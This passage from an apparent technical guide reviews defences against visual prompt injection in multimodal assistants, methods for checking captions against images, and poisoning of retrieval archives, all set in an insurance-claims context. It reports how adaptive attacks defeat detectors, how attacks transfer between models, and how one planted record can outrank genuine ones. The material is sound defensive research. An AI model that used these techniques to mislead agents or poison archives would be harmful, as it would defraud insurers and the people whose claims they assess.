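| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

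The formula overstates the risk in every row, but the measured rates still rise steeply. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the attack success rate after many attempts and the number of attempts made. The limits on resubmissions and feedback suggested for edit detectors also help here, and the insurer can pause a claim after a suspected injection. These measures won't stop an attacker who practises on a different system first.

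### Text recognition and a classifier

The most direct check is to extract the text from an image with OCR and have a classifier decide whether any of it is an instruction to the model. The insurer already runs OCR to compare versions of each page, so this check adds little work.

Published results are poor for extracting text from images and checking it with detectors designed for text. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such detectors on images and screenshots. Four of them found between 0% and 7% of the attacks on average. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a separate language model to find and remove injections, averaged 29%. It found 76–78% on VPI-Bench, a collection in which the attacker's goal is explicit in the injected messages. Extraction took 79 seconds per screenshot with the software used for this comparison, which is acceptable for a claim that can wait a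 few hours but far too slow for an agent that needs to click every few seconds.

Invoices are hard for a classifier to screen because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. The insurer could narrow the search to text that addresses a computer system or says how to assess the claim, since a garage has little honest reason to write either. But an attacker can avoid such wording, and the classifier can't detect text that OCR missed.

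### Detectors that look at the whole screenshot

SnapGuard adds a measurement of the picture itself. It converts a screenshot to grey and calculates at each pixel how sharply the brightness changes, a value g. It then computes the variance of g over the whole picture:

φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))².

The variance is high for a busy page with photographs, text and empty areas, and low for a page where brightness changes little or by similar amounts everywhere. Du's team found that malicious images tend to have unusually low values, so they flag images below 4,450, a threshold chosen so that only about 5% of harmless images are flagged. Two harmless examples in their paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672.

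A second branch of the software runs OCR twice, once on the original image and once on a version with the nearly white areas inverted, which makes pale text easier to read. It then looks for phrases meant to prompt a click, request credentials, offer a link or override other instructions.

The team tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. The table compares it with GPT-4o prompted to detect attacks, and with OCR followed by PromptArmor.

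| Attack collection | What the attacker adds | GPT-4o | OCR and PromptArmor | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, browser pages | Visible instructions | 89% | 76% | 82% |
| WASP | Posts on sites such as Reddit | 92% | 38% | 71% |
| Pop-up | Dialogue windows | 84% | 0% | 70% |
| VWA, embedded images | Pixel changes in product pictures | 4% | 0% | 75% |
| WebInject | Pixel changes across a page | 0% | 0% | 53% |
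| VWA, screenshots | Pixel changes seen in a full screenshot | 0% | 0% | 13% |

GPT-4o is the best of the three at finding attacks that use words, but it misses nearly all the pixel changes. SnapGuard can detect some of those, but it does poorly on full screenshots. It is also faster, taking 1.81 seconds per image compared with GPT-4o's 14.5, and needs no graphics processor.

SnapGuard's drawback is false alarms. It flagged 4% of harmless embedded images and 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none. If an agent takes 20 screenshots during a task and each independently has a 14% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. Consecutive screenshots resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but frequent interruptions are still likely. The threshold may not suit photographs of cars, because a close-up of a smooth white car door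 has little variation in brightness whether or not anyone has tampered with the image.

### Warnings and trained priorities

An operator can add a warning to the system prompt, telling the model to ignore instructions in images or dismiss pop-ups. This takes almost no effort and makes the model more likely to treat such content as suspicious. But the warning is only more text, and the model still has to recognise the attack.

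AdaptiveVPI, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' benchmark for web agents, includes three published warnings as defences. Agents that could see both the screenshot and a list of page elements completed the attacker's action in 89.3% of runs without any defence and in 89.4–93.7% with the warnings. Worked examples of cautious reasoning did not help these agents either (90.9%), but they reduced the rate from 92.0% to 36.9% for agents that saw only screenshots. The examples covered situations close to the ones in the test.

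Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. They give the model conflicting instructions from the operator, the user and outside content, and train it to follow the more privileged source. Developers also train models on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find successful attacks so that OpenAI can correct the weaknesses before release. OpenAI adds that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so high scores on those tests no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

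The developer has to do the training, and the operator can only choose a well-trained model and use it properly, which includes telling the model where content came from. If the model's interface allows it, the insurer's software should deliver the invoice as a tool result and reserve the user's turn for the adjuster, so that the model doesn't give the invoice the same authority as the adjuster.

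### Rendering untrusted text as an image

The conflict tests in *Render Before Reading* showed that models follow instructions given as text more readily than instructions shown in images. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to build a defence called Pictionary. Software converts all untrusted text into images of black type on white, while the operator's and the user's instructions remain text. The model can still read the untrusted content but is less likely to follow instructions in it.

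The team tested ten models with fixed attacks. For attacks in documents supplied by the user, the defence cut the success rate from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64% on Grok 4.3. Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. The researchers combined two automated attackers with 144 hours of work by seven human experts and counted a case as compromised if any of their attacks succeeded. On banking tasks, the share of compromised cases fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 100% to 97.8%. The insurer would have to test the defence on its own model before relying on it.

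Replacing text with images lowers performance more when the task requires exact reading. On customer service tasks, the completion rate fell by about one or two percentage points. On software engineering tasks, where one misread character can ruin an edit, it fell by 9 or 10 points for two of three models. Images also use more tokens than the text they replace, although the total cost at most doubled in the team's measurements.

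Pictionary suits the typed description of the accident, but it gives no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a notice in the claimant's photograph. An injected line in an invoice stays in the weaker image form if the converter gives the model only the rendered page. If the converter also passes on the recognised text, the model receives the line as text, the form that models follow most readily. The insurer should therefore send the model only the page and keep the recognised text for the filters. Policy numbers and amounts can remain text if they come from form fields that accept only digits, since nobody can write an instruction there.

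### Comparing what the inputs predict

To catch attacks split between image and text, Yeon and colleagues compare predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together.

Their system, FlowGuard, draws on a theory that divides the information two inputs give about an output. If T is the text, V the image and Y the model's answer, then

I(Y; T, V) = R + U_T + U_V + S.

The left side is the total information the two inputs give about the answer. R is the information found in both, U_T is found only in the text, U_V is found only in the image, and S is available only when the two are combined. In an honest claim, the description and the photograph should both indicate a dented rear door, so R is high. If the assistant approves a payment that neither the photograph nor the description would support alone, S is suspiciously high. If writing in the picture determines the answer, U_V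 may dominate.

FlowGuard learns the normal pattern from harmless inputs only, so it needs no attack examples for training. Yeon and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of attacks it had not seen from over 90% to under 15%, with less than 3% loss of usefulness. Unseen attacks are a better test than familiar ones, but attacks designed to defeat FlowGuard would be harder to stop. FlowGuard also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which a hosted service may not provide. An alarm would not prove an attack, because an insurance claimant who uploads the wrong photograph by mistake could also produce an unusual pattern.

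### AdaptiveVPI: attacks adjusted to the defence

In most of the tests above, the attackers didn't know the defence when they prepared their attacks. In November 2026, AdaptiveVPI measured what happens when they do. Its benchmark has 360 pages based on ten real websites, with 180 pages for each of two types of agent. Computer-use agents see only screenshots, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. For each type, the researchers combined every website with six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. The pop-ups look like routine security checks, sign-in prompts and permission requests, and the screenshot doesn't show where their buttons lead.

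Zhang and colleagues divide a hijacking into three stages. In *diversion*, the agent reaches the attacker's page. In *engagement*, it interacts with that page. In *compromise*, it completes the attacker's action by typing into a fake sign-in form, granting a permission or requesting a file. A download counts only towards compromise because it can start with one click and needs no further page. Separating the stages helps defenders because an agent that reaches the attacker's page and leaves has done far less damage than one that enters a password there.

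Adaptive attacks had an average compromise rate of 91.87% across 10 defence configurations for computer-use agents and 91.99% across 11 for browser-use agents. The table gives the rates for the defences that had reduced compromise on the original pages, and for the larger version of WARD, a detector trained on malicious web pages.

| Defence | Browser-use agent: fixed attack | Browser-use agent: adaptive attack | Computer-use agent: fixed attack | Computer-use agent: adaptive attack |
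|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

The averages should be read with care because most defences hardly affected the fixed attacks, so adaptation could not make these defences much worse. The effect of adaptation is clearest with SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from its check on brightness variation, which many browser screenshots failed because they had plain borders. SnapGuard was therefore partly detecting the layout of the test pages, which explains why its apparent protection was so fragile.

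Before each action, DeAction uses a second model to compare the action with the user's task and blocks it if they don't match. This can catch an innocent-looking pop-up, because granting notifications has nothing to do with a task such as finding a cheap television. But on harmless pages, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs, compared with only 5 of 60 runs with computer-use agents.

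The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The compromise rate on those pages fell to zero, but the detector then flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups in the browser-use test and 38.9% in the computer-use test, up from 1.1% in both. It had apparently learned to associate pop-ups in general with attacks.

AdaptiveVPI tests defences under severe conditions, so its results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. The pages are local simulations with a screenshot of a real website as the background. The attacker knows how the defence works and gets up to ten rounds of feedback for each page, including the defence's explanations, which a careful operator would withhold. The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that failed around 90% of the time with no defence, so better-trained models may do much better. Typing anything into the sign-in form counted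 as compromise, even if it wasn't a real password. The benchmark doesn't cover pixel changes.

The feedback limit is less reassuring because attacks can transfer between models. Pages prepared against Qwen's model also worked, without further adjustment, on agents using Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with average compromise rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. These are also fairly small open models, but the result shows that an attacker can practise in private and then use the finished page once, so a limit on resubmissions would not count the practice attempts.

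### Filtering content or limiting actions

A filter is meant to stop injected instructions from misleading the model, while a limit on actions reduces the damage when they do. Suppose attackers send the insurer 1,000 injected invoices, and 2% of them would mislead the assistant. If a filter catches 70% of the injections, about 6 still succeed. If the assistant can pay up to £5,000 per claim on its own, those 6 could cost £30,000. If it can pay only £500 without approval, they could cost £3,000. The filter might catch less than 70%, because an attacker will choose text that gets past both the filter and the model, but the payment limit still applies when the filter misses an injection.

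Filters help when the developer fits them closely to the product, but relying on them alone is risky. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against its browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

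The case for limits is strongest for agents with many tools. Anthropic explains that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes limits on a coding agent, including configurable network access and a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs.

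For the price check at the parts supplier, the insurer could give the assistant a browser that opens only approved suppliers' sites, cannot download files and holds no passwords. AdaptiveVPI did not test such a list, but its sign-in and permission attacks depended on sending the agent to an attacker's site. A list would be less useful against an instruction posted on an approved site, and it doesn't work for tasks that need the open web. More elaborate systems track data from untrusted sources and prevent it from influencing sensitive actions. *Render Before Reading* notes that such systems can sometimes give provable guarantees but take a lot of work to build and integrate.

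User confirmation relies on a person to limit what the assistant can do. The software, not the assistant, should write the confirmation message, because a misled assistant may describe a harmful action as routine. The message should show the actual recipient, amount or web address. The insurer should reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages sent outside the company, because an adjuster who has to approve every click will soon approve without reading.

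Limits on the assistant's actions don't stop an injected line from changing its recommendation, because writing a recommendation is what this insurer's assistant is supposed to do. One remedy is to divide the work between two models. The first reads the invoice, has no tools, and may return only fixed fields such as the date, the parts and the total. Ordinary software checks that each field has the right form, and the second model writes the report without seeing the invoice. The garage can still state a false total, but it can no longer send instructions to the model that makes the recommendation. The photograph is harder to reduce to fields, because a description of damage needs free text. For the photograph, the insurer still depends on filters, a well-trained model, and requiring evidence for each finding before anyone acts on it.

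The insurer should set the limits first, since they hold even when an attacker has studied the filters. OCR with a classifier is still worth running on every claim because it costs little, catches careless attempts, and gives the fraud team a record of who tried.

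## Checking a caption against its image

A genuine photograph with no injected instructions can still come with a false description. In 2017, Jaiswal and colleagues defined *semantic integrity* as the consistency of information across the parts of a package, such as an image and its caption. They assumed that nobody had altered the image and asked only whether the text belonged to it.

Judging consistency takes prior knowledge. In the Eiffel Tower example, a reader has to be familiar with Las Vegas to spot the false caption. Jaiswal's group drew this knowledge from a reference dataset, a large collection of image-caption pairs that the user trusts. They trained a neural network on the collection to give each pair a consistency score, then trained a second program on the normal range of those scores. A new pair that scores outside the range is suspicious. The method needs no examples of false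 captions, so an insurer could in principle use its archive of past claims as the reference.

The results depended on how literal the captions were. The F1 score was 0.94 on MS COCO and 0.89 on Flickr30K, where captions describe what the picture shows. It fell to 0.75 on ordinary photographs from Flickr, where people often write about things outside the frame, as claimants do when they explain how a dent came about. The false captions in these tests came from other images chosen at random, which makes them much easier to reject than captions that are wrong in only one detail.

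### Overall similarity

CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million image-caption pairs so that related pictures and sentences get similar vectors. If u is the image's vector and v is the caption's, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

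Suppose a real photograph shows a flooded street in Leeds, and its vector is (8, 5, 1), with one entry each for flooding, streets and the particular city. Actual vectors have hundreds of entries with no simple meaning.

| Caption | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A flooded street in Leeds | (8, 4, 1) | 0.996 |
| A flooded street in Hull | (8, 4, −1) | 0.972 |
| The river burst its banks on Sunday | (8, 2, 0) | 0.946 |
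| A busy shopping street in Leeds | (0, 8, 1) | 0.536 |

The caption about the shopping street scores low enough to reject easily. But the caption that wrongly names the city as Hull scores almost as high as the correct one, and higher than the true sentence about the river. Any threshold that rejected the Hull caption would also reject the river sentence, so similarity alone cannot separate the Hull caption from the true ones.

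Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) showed the same problem with real news in *NewsCLIPpings*. When they gave CLIP a caption and five pictures, one correct and four random, it chose the correct one 97.39% of the time. They then searched the photographs of four news organisations for wrong pictures that would be harder to reject. Some fitted the caption's general meaning, some showed the same person at another event, and some showed the same type of place. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, one search returned a picture of flooding in New York. They selected the final pairs so that CLIP's similarity score would be higher for the wrong picture half the time.

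Further training helped only a little. A version of CLIP trained to tell true pairs from false ones classified 60% of the mixed test set correctly, and 66% after training on all the available data. Workers who judged 200 pairs without a search engine also averaged 66%. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones.

Luo's team also found a weakness in an earlier test, TamperedNews, which contains false articles made by swapping names in the text. On one part of it, a model given only the names and no pictures chose the right article 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the original system, which used both. NewsCLIPpings avoids this by using every caption twice, once with the right picture and once with a wrong one. A buyer can look for a similar weakness in a caption checker by asking for its score with the pictures hidden. If the score hardly drops, the checker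 relies mostly on the text.

### People, places and events

A single similarity score doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2025), in *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, therefore checked each name separately. Their system, LVLM4CEC, uses standard language-processing software to find the people, places and events in an article, then asks a multimodal model a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether a named politician is visible in the picture.

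Models often fail to recognise less famous people and places. For these, the system can collect reference pictures from search engines and ask the model to compare each one with the news photograph. The system then takes the majority answer, which limits the harm from a reference picture that shows the wrong person. The team reports that reference pictures improved accuracy for people and events.

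Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. LLaVA-1.5 was right 68% of the time when asked whether a person was shown in the image and told to answer yes or no, but only 29% of the time, worse than random guessing, when asked whether the content of the image was consistent with the person. For events, the consistency question was the best of the four tested, with 78% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 and 87% for another model, InstructBLIP. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but an operator should still choose one wording for each kind of entity and test it before use.

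A "no" from the model doesn't prove that the caption is false. Luo and colleagues point out that honest news captions often mention people who aren't in the picture. In the flood example, an entity check would at least identify the city as the claim to verify. But if the photograph has no landmark or street sign, the right answer is "can't tell", which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow.

### Where the picture appeared before

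A picture's history can sometimes show that its caption is wrong when the picture alone doesn't. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies on the web and the text published with them. If a newspaper printed a photograph in 2019, the photograph cannot show a flood in 2026. Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence that a picture is recent, because it may have stayed on somebody's phone for years.

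*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) compares two captions that have appeared with the same picture. The software finds up to ten objects in the image and picks the one that best fits each caption. If the two captions refer to largely the same region but have different meanings, it marks the image as out of context. It was right on 85% of 1,700 test images, half of which were out of context. An insurer could apply the same rule when a fingerprint search finds an older claim with the same photograph, and ask for an explanation if the two claims describe the same dent differently.

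COSMOS probably misses conflicts between captions that differ only in a name, because the software replaces names with general words such as "person" or "location" before it processes the captions. If two captions differed only in placing the same flood in Leeds or in Hull, they would become identical and the rule would pass them. Aneja's team also stresses that a pass is no evidence of truth, since both captions may contain the same error.

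Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) built *SNIFFER*, a system that checks a caption using both the image and the image's history on the web. They noticed that photographs of public figures giving speeches look much alike, so it is often almost impossible to tell from the picture alone which event it shows. *SNIFFER* first compares the caption with the image, with help from a Google service that recognises people and things in pictures. It then gives a language model the caption and the text of web pages where the image has appeared, and asks whether the pages support the caption. Finally, the language model uses both results to write a verdict with an explanation.

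SNIFFER is an adapted version of InstructBLIP. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), InstructBLIP classifies 47.4% of NewsCLIPpings pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qi's team reports an improvement of more than 40%, which would mean an accuracy of about 88% if the figure is in percentage points. SNIFFER's explanations require the same caution as FakeShield's, because SNIFFER learned to explain false pairs from examples that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the pictures. GPT-4 worked from the two original captions and a basic description of the image.

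NewsCLIPpings also gives misleadingly high scores to any system that searches the web, because a news organisation had already published every picture in it with a correct caption. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes an extended version that supplies such evidence with each pair, including captions found by image search. Jaiswal's group likewise kept copies of the test images out of its reference dataset because ordinary image retrieval would otherwise have been enough to solve the task. A claimant's new photograph normally has no history on the web, but a search is still worthwhile because it can catch someone who has downloaded a picture of another person's car.

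### Scenes that could not exist

In DGM4, a 2023 dataset of about 230,000 news image-caption pairs, the image may have a swapped face or a changed facial expression, and the caption may be replaced or given a different tone. The dataset's creators also developed HAMMER, a detector that identifies manipulated pairs, classifies the type of edit and marks the affected image region and words.

All of these edits are local. *DGM4+* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025) added 5,000 pairs with AI-generated images in which the whole scene is implausible, such as a teacher calmly addressing students on the surface of Mars. The caption describes the image accurately in 2,000 pairs, has an added emotional phrase in 1,500, and describes something else in 1,500. HAMMER classified only 19.1% of the new pairs as manipulated. It was trained to detect altered faces and words, and its edit types do not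 include impossible backgrounds.

*SGS* (2025) describes a much simpler check that did better. The software generates separate captions for the people and the background, and flags the image if the captions have too little in common. It flagged 94.3% of the pairs. But every pair in the test was inconsistent, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the false positive rate is unknown. The software might also flag a genuine photo of a claimant standing in front of a supermarket, because its two captions could have little in common.

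In *MiD-VLM* (October 2026), Prasad and Chakravarthi trained a detector on the DGM4+ dataset to decide whether an image-caption pair is authentic or manipulated, name the type of manipulation (a swapped caption or a changed attribute) and mark the misleading words. The detector feeds the output of two existing encoders into Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal model, and training changed only about 0.12% of that model's parameters. The researchers used 3,500 pairs for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing.

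On the validation pairs, MiD-VLM reached an accuracy of 96.1% and an F1 score of 0.968. The researchers also used these pairs to choose the best version of the model, which slightly inflates the scores. There is no result for the test pairs because their labels are not public. The detector was much weaker at finding the misleading words. It marked none in 207 of 446 manipulated pairs, so an adjuster would often learn that a description was wrong but not which words were misleading.

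The paper compares MiD-VLM's accuracy with HAMMER's 19.1%, but the two figures measure different things. HAMMER had to flag every pair in DGM4+. MiD-VLM's training set contains 1,400 "authentic" pairs, exactly 70% of the 2,000 with accurate captions, so "authentic" apparently means that the caption fits a generated image. The detector is therefore checking whether the caption matches the image, and would presumably accept a generated image of a teacher on Mars if the caption mentioned Mars.

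A program could probably also classify many of the captions correctly without using the pictures. Singh's group had a language model write the accurate captions without any place names, but used templates with city names for many of the inaccurate ones. Prasad and Chakravarthi don't report a score with the pictures hidden, so readers can't tell how much of the 96.1% comes from comparing image and text.

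### When the text fits the forgery

A careful forger can edit a picture first and then have a multimodal model write text to match it. *The Coherence Trap* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) explains why this defeats many detectors. These detectors learn to treat a mismatch between image and text as the sign of manipulation. In the DGM4 dataset, the edits to the picture and the text were made independently, so they often didn't match. A model that can see the edited picture writes a fluent story that fits it, which leaves no mismatch for the detector to find.

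To study this, the team built MDSM, a dataset of 441,423 image-text pairs. They started with more than 2.1 million pairs from news collections and kept those with a face in the picture and a person's name in the text. They replaced the main face in some pictures and changed its expression in others. Qwen2-VL then wrote false text to match the edited picture, including the new person's name. Other pairs combine an edited picture with otherwise genuine text, or a genuine picture with an invented story.

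The team's detector, AMD, first looks for signs of manipulation, much as forensic tools for edited pixels do. It then considers the image and text together and gives a verdict, the type of edit and the location of the edited region. After training on pairs from The Guardian, it averaged 88.2% accuracy across five news outlets including The Guardian, and 87.4% across the four it had not trained on. HAMMER averaged 74.3% with the same training, so matching text makes older designs less accurate but not useless. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, with no special training, averaged 33.9% and 38.8%. Accuracy so far below 50% suggests that they accepted most of the manipulated pairs.

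An invented story paired with a genuine photograph was harder to detect than an edited picture, because the photograph has no trace of editing. On unfamiliar outlets, a version of AMD trained on The New York Times had an average precision of 57.5% for such stories, compared with 71.4% for pictures with altered expressions. The detector may partly be recognising the style of machine-written prose. If so, it could wrongly flag an honest claimant who asked a chatbot to tidy up the description.

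For the insurer, close agreement between a description and a photograph should never make up for a missing manifest or a suspicious edit.

### Regenerated pictures and planted evidence

Systems that search for outside evidence depend on what the search returns. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026) with DriftBench, a set of 16,000 news items. They took 2,000 true and 2,000 false pairs from NewsCLIPpings and used generative AI to make new versions. Some have a rephrased caption, some have a regenerated picture that looks different but keeps the general content, and some are entirely invented. The team tested three general-purpose models and three specialised detectors.

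Rephrasing the caption had little effect, but regenerating the picture and keeping the original caption lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 14.8 percentage points on average. The regenerated picture could mislead the model directly, and it also made a reverse image search less likely to find the original event.

The researchers then added false evidence to the search results, imitating someone who posts misleading pages for a detector to find. The table shows the accuracy at each stage.

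| Detector | Original pairs | Regenerated pictures | Regenerated pictures and false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

False evidence lowered SNIFFER's accuracy by 3.2 points and LEMMA's by 27.0, the largest drop of any system. Li and colleagues still describe the specialised detectors, including LEMMA, as more stable than the general models. In one case, a false caption described a named racehorse trainer enjoying the morning after a big win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first rejected the match between image and caption, then accepted it when the search results included a planted title that repeated the caption's story.

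The middle column should be read differently because some of the answers scored as errors there would be correct decisions for an insurer. GPT-4o-mini recognised 75.6% of true pairs as true in their original form, but only 35.7% after the pictures had been regenerated. The benchmark counts the pairs the model did not recognise as errors because the news is still true. But a regenerated picture isn't a photograph of the event, so in an insurance claim, a regenerated picture of a dent is not evidence of damage.

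The last column shows the more serious risk. An insurer that lets its assistant search the web should give more weight to pages that existed before the claim, and treat pages with nearly identical wording as one source. A page that repeats the claimant's description and appeared after the accident is not evidence for the claim, since the claimant could have written it.

### Checking a description claim by claim

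The photograph supports two of the flood caption's claims but doesn't show whether the third is true. A procedure that reports supported and unresolved claims separately is more useful than one that gives a single score.

1. Split the description into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "Hail dented my blue car on Tuesday" contains a colour, a dent, a cause and a date.
2. Before anyone looks at the picture, write down what it would have to show to support or contradict each claim. For many dates and causes, no picture could do either.
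3. Ask the model an open question about each claim, such as what colour the car is, without showing it the description. Models tend to believe text over an image, so a question that contains the expected answer may get that answer back. Ask the model also to point to the part of the picture it relied on.
4. Compare the answers with the description, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not decidable from the image.
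5. Look for outside evidence on the undecidable claims, and record it separately so that nobody later mistakes a weather report for something in the photograph.

Suppose a claimant writes: "On Tuesday night, hail dented the rear left door of my blue hatchback and cracked the rear window. It was parked outside my house in Leeds." The photograph shows the car in daylight against a plain brick wall.

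| Claim | What the photograph shows | Mark | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is a blue hatchback | A blue hatchback | Supported | Compare the number plate with the policy |
| The rear left door is dented | A dent in that door | Supported | Check the region for edits |
| The rear window is cracked | The whole window, apparently intact | Contradicted | Look at the full-size file, then ask for a close-up |
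| Hail caused the dent | One dent with many possible causes | Not decidable | Ask for photographs of the roof and bonnet |
| It happened on Tuesday night | Nothing that gives a date | Not decidable | Check weather records and any signed capture date |
| The car was outside the claimant's house | A brick wall | Not decidable | Ask for a wider view of the street |

A strict rule should separate "contradicted" from "not decidable". Something missing from a picture contradicts a claim only if it would have to be visible were the claim true. The intact window counts as a contradiction because the whole window is in view. If the frame had cut it off, the claim would be "not decidable". The rule should also require the model to mark a claim "not decidable" when the canonical copy is too small or blurred to show the detail.

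"Supported" means only that the picture shows what the claim describes, so the mark is worth no more than the evidence about the file.

The insurer should consider each claim that affects the payment instead of averaging the marks. A description with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim would average 90%, even if the contradicted claim is the one that could cost the insurer the most. In the example, the colour of the car hardly matters once the number plate matches, but the cause and date of the damage may decide whether the policy covers it.

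Splitting the description also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If the model wrongly marks a true claim as contradicted 3% of the time, and its errors are independent, an honest description with ten claims has a 26% chance of at least one false contradiction (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Checking again with a larger copy of the relevant region will remove some of these before they reach the adjuster. The published tests mostly cover news, so the insurer has to measure the error rate on its own insurance claims, including how often the model marks a statement as supported when there is no way to tell.

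### When a person must decide

If a contradiction that affects the payment remains after the second look, a person should decide what it means. The claimant may have uploaded the wrong photograph, mixed up left and right, or lied, and the picture alone won't show which. A person should also decide when the photograph conflicts with the outside evidence, when the case depends on a single web page, or when the insurer would have to identify someone from their face.

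A person needs to review a claim that the image can't confirm or refute if the payment depends on it and no further evidence is available. The software must not refuse payment just because the claim is undecidable, since most honest photographs don't prove when or why a dent appeared. It also must not approve payment just because everything else fits.

The reviewer needs time and sources as well as the picture. In the NewsCLIPpings study, workers were right 76% of the time when they felt no need for a search engine, but only 59% when they thought one would help. An adjuster who sees only the photograph and the description would be in the same position as those workers. The insurer should give the adjuster the marked claims, the original file, any earlier uses of the picture and the weather records, and let them contact the claimant before deciding.

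## Protecting stored images and captions used for retrieval and training

A false record in the insurer's archive can affect decisions on later, honest claims. Poisoning means planting altered items in the archive a model searches or the data a developer trains it on.

### How the assistant finds past claims

An embedding model such as CLIP turns every stored item into a vector in advance. When a claim arrives, the same model turns the query (a text, a photograph or both) into a vector, and software calculates the cosine similarity between that vector and each stored one. The k items with the highest scores go into the prompt, and the multimodal model uses them to write its answer. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that filters out irrelevant items from those fetched.

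No one reads the archive during retrieval. If the system retrieves the top three records (k = 3), a planted record only has to rank above the third-best genuine one to reach the model.

### How one record can reach many answers

Most false records would turn up only for queries on their own subject, but an altered image can sometimes rank high for every query. This can happen with older embedding models because they place nearly all texts in one region of the vector space and nearly all images in another, a separation called the modality gap. The correct image then gets only a moderate score for a text query, and an image whose vector lies among the texts can outrank it on any subject.

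In this invented example, the first entry of each vector separates text from images, the second stands for hail, and the third for parking dents.

| Stored picture | Vector | Similarity to "hail damage" (8, 3, 0) | Similarity to "parking dents" (8, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail damage | (1, 9, 0) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parking dent | (1, 0, 9) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Altered picture | (9, 1, 1) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

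The altered picture ranks first in both searches. Without the gap, the first entry would disappear, and the altered picture would score 0.71 on each query while the right photograph would score exactly 1. A picture equally close to n unrelated subjects scores only 1/√n on each, or 0.1 for a hundred subjects.

### Tests of poisoned retrieval

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested searches over images of document pages, which an archive of scanned invoices might use. They added one altered page to a collection of 1,000. With CLIP, a page designed to match every question ranked first for 90–98% of them. With ColPali and GME, newer models with almost no modality gap, such a page never ranked first and reached the top five for only 5–19% of questions. The newer models also search better. Before any attack, ColPali ranked the correct page first for 67% of questions,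 compared with 21% for CLIP. However, figures from a separate test of one defence imply that ColPali did sometimes rank the altered page first. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so an insurer should test its own retriever.

The newer models were more vulnerable to a page aimed at a single question. Such a page ranked first in two or three of five runs with ColPali, and in three or four of five with GME. It never appeared for unrelated questions, so an employee testing the archive with ordinary searches would not find it. These attackers had full access to the models. Pages optimised on other models failed completely, but some pages that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash generated on request ranked first, and a few of those changed the answer.

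In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of 481,782 image-text pairs. Each query combined a picture with a question, much as a new claim does. They planted five pairs for each of 50 target questions, or about 0.05% of the collection in total. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average, and correct answers fell from 94% to 2%.

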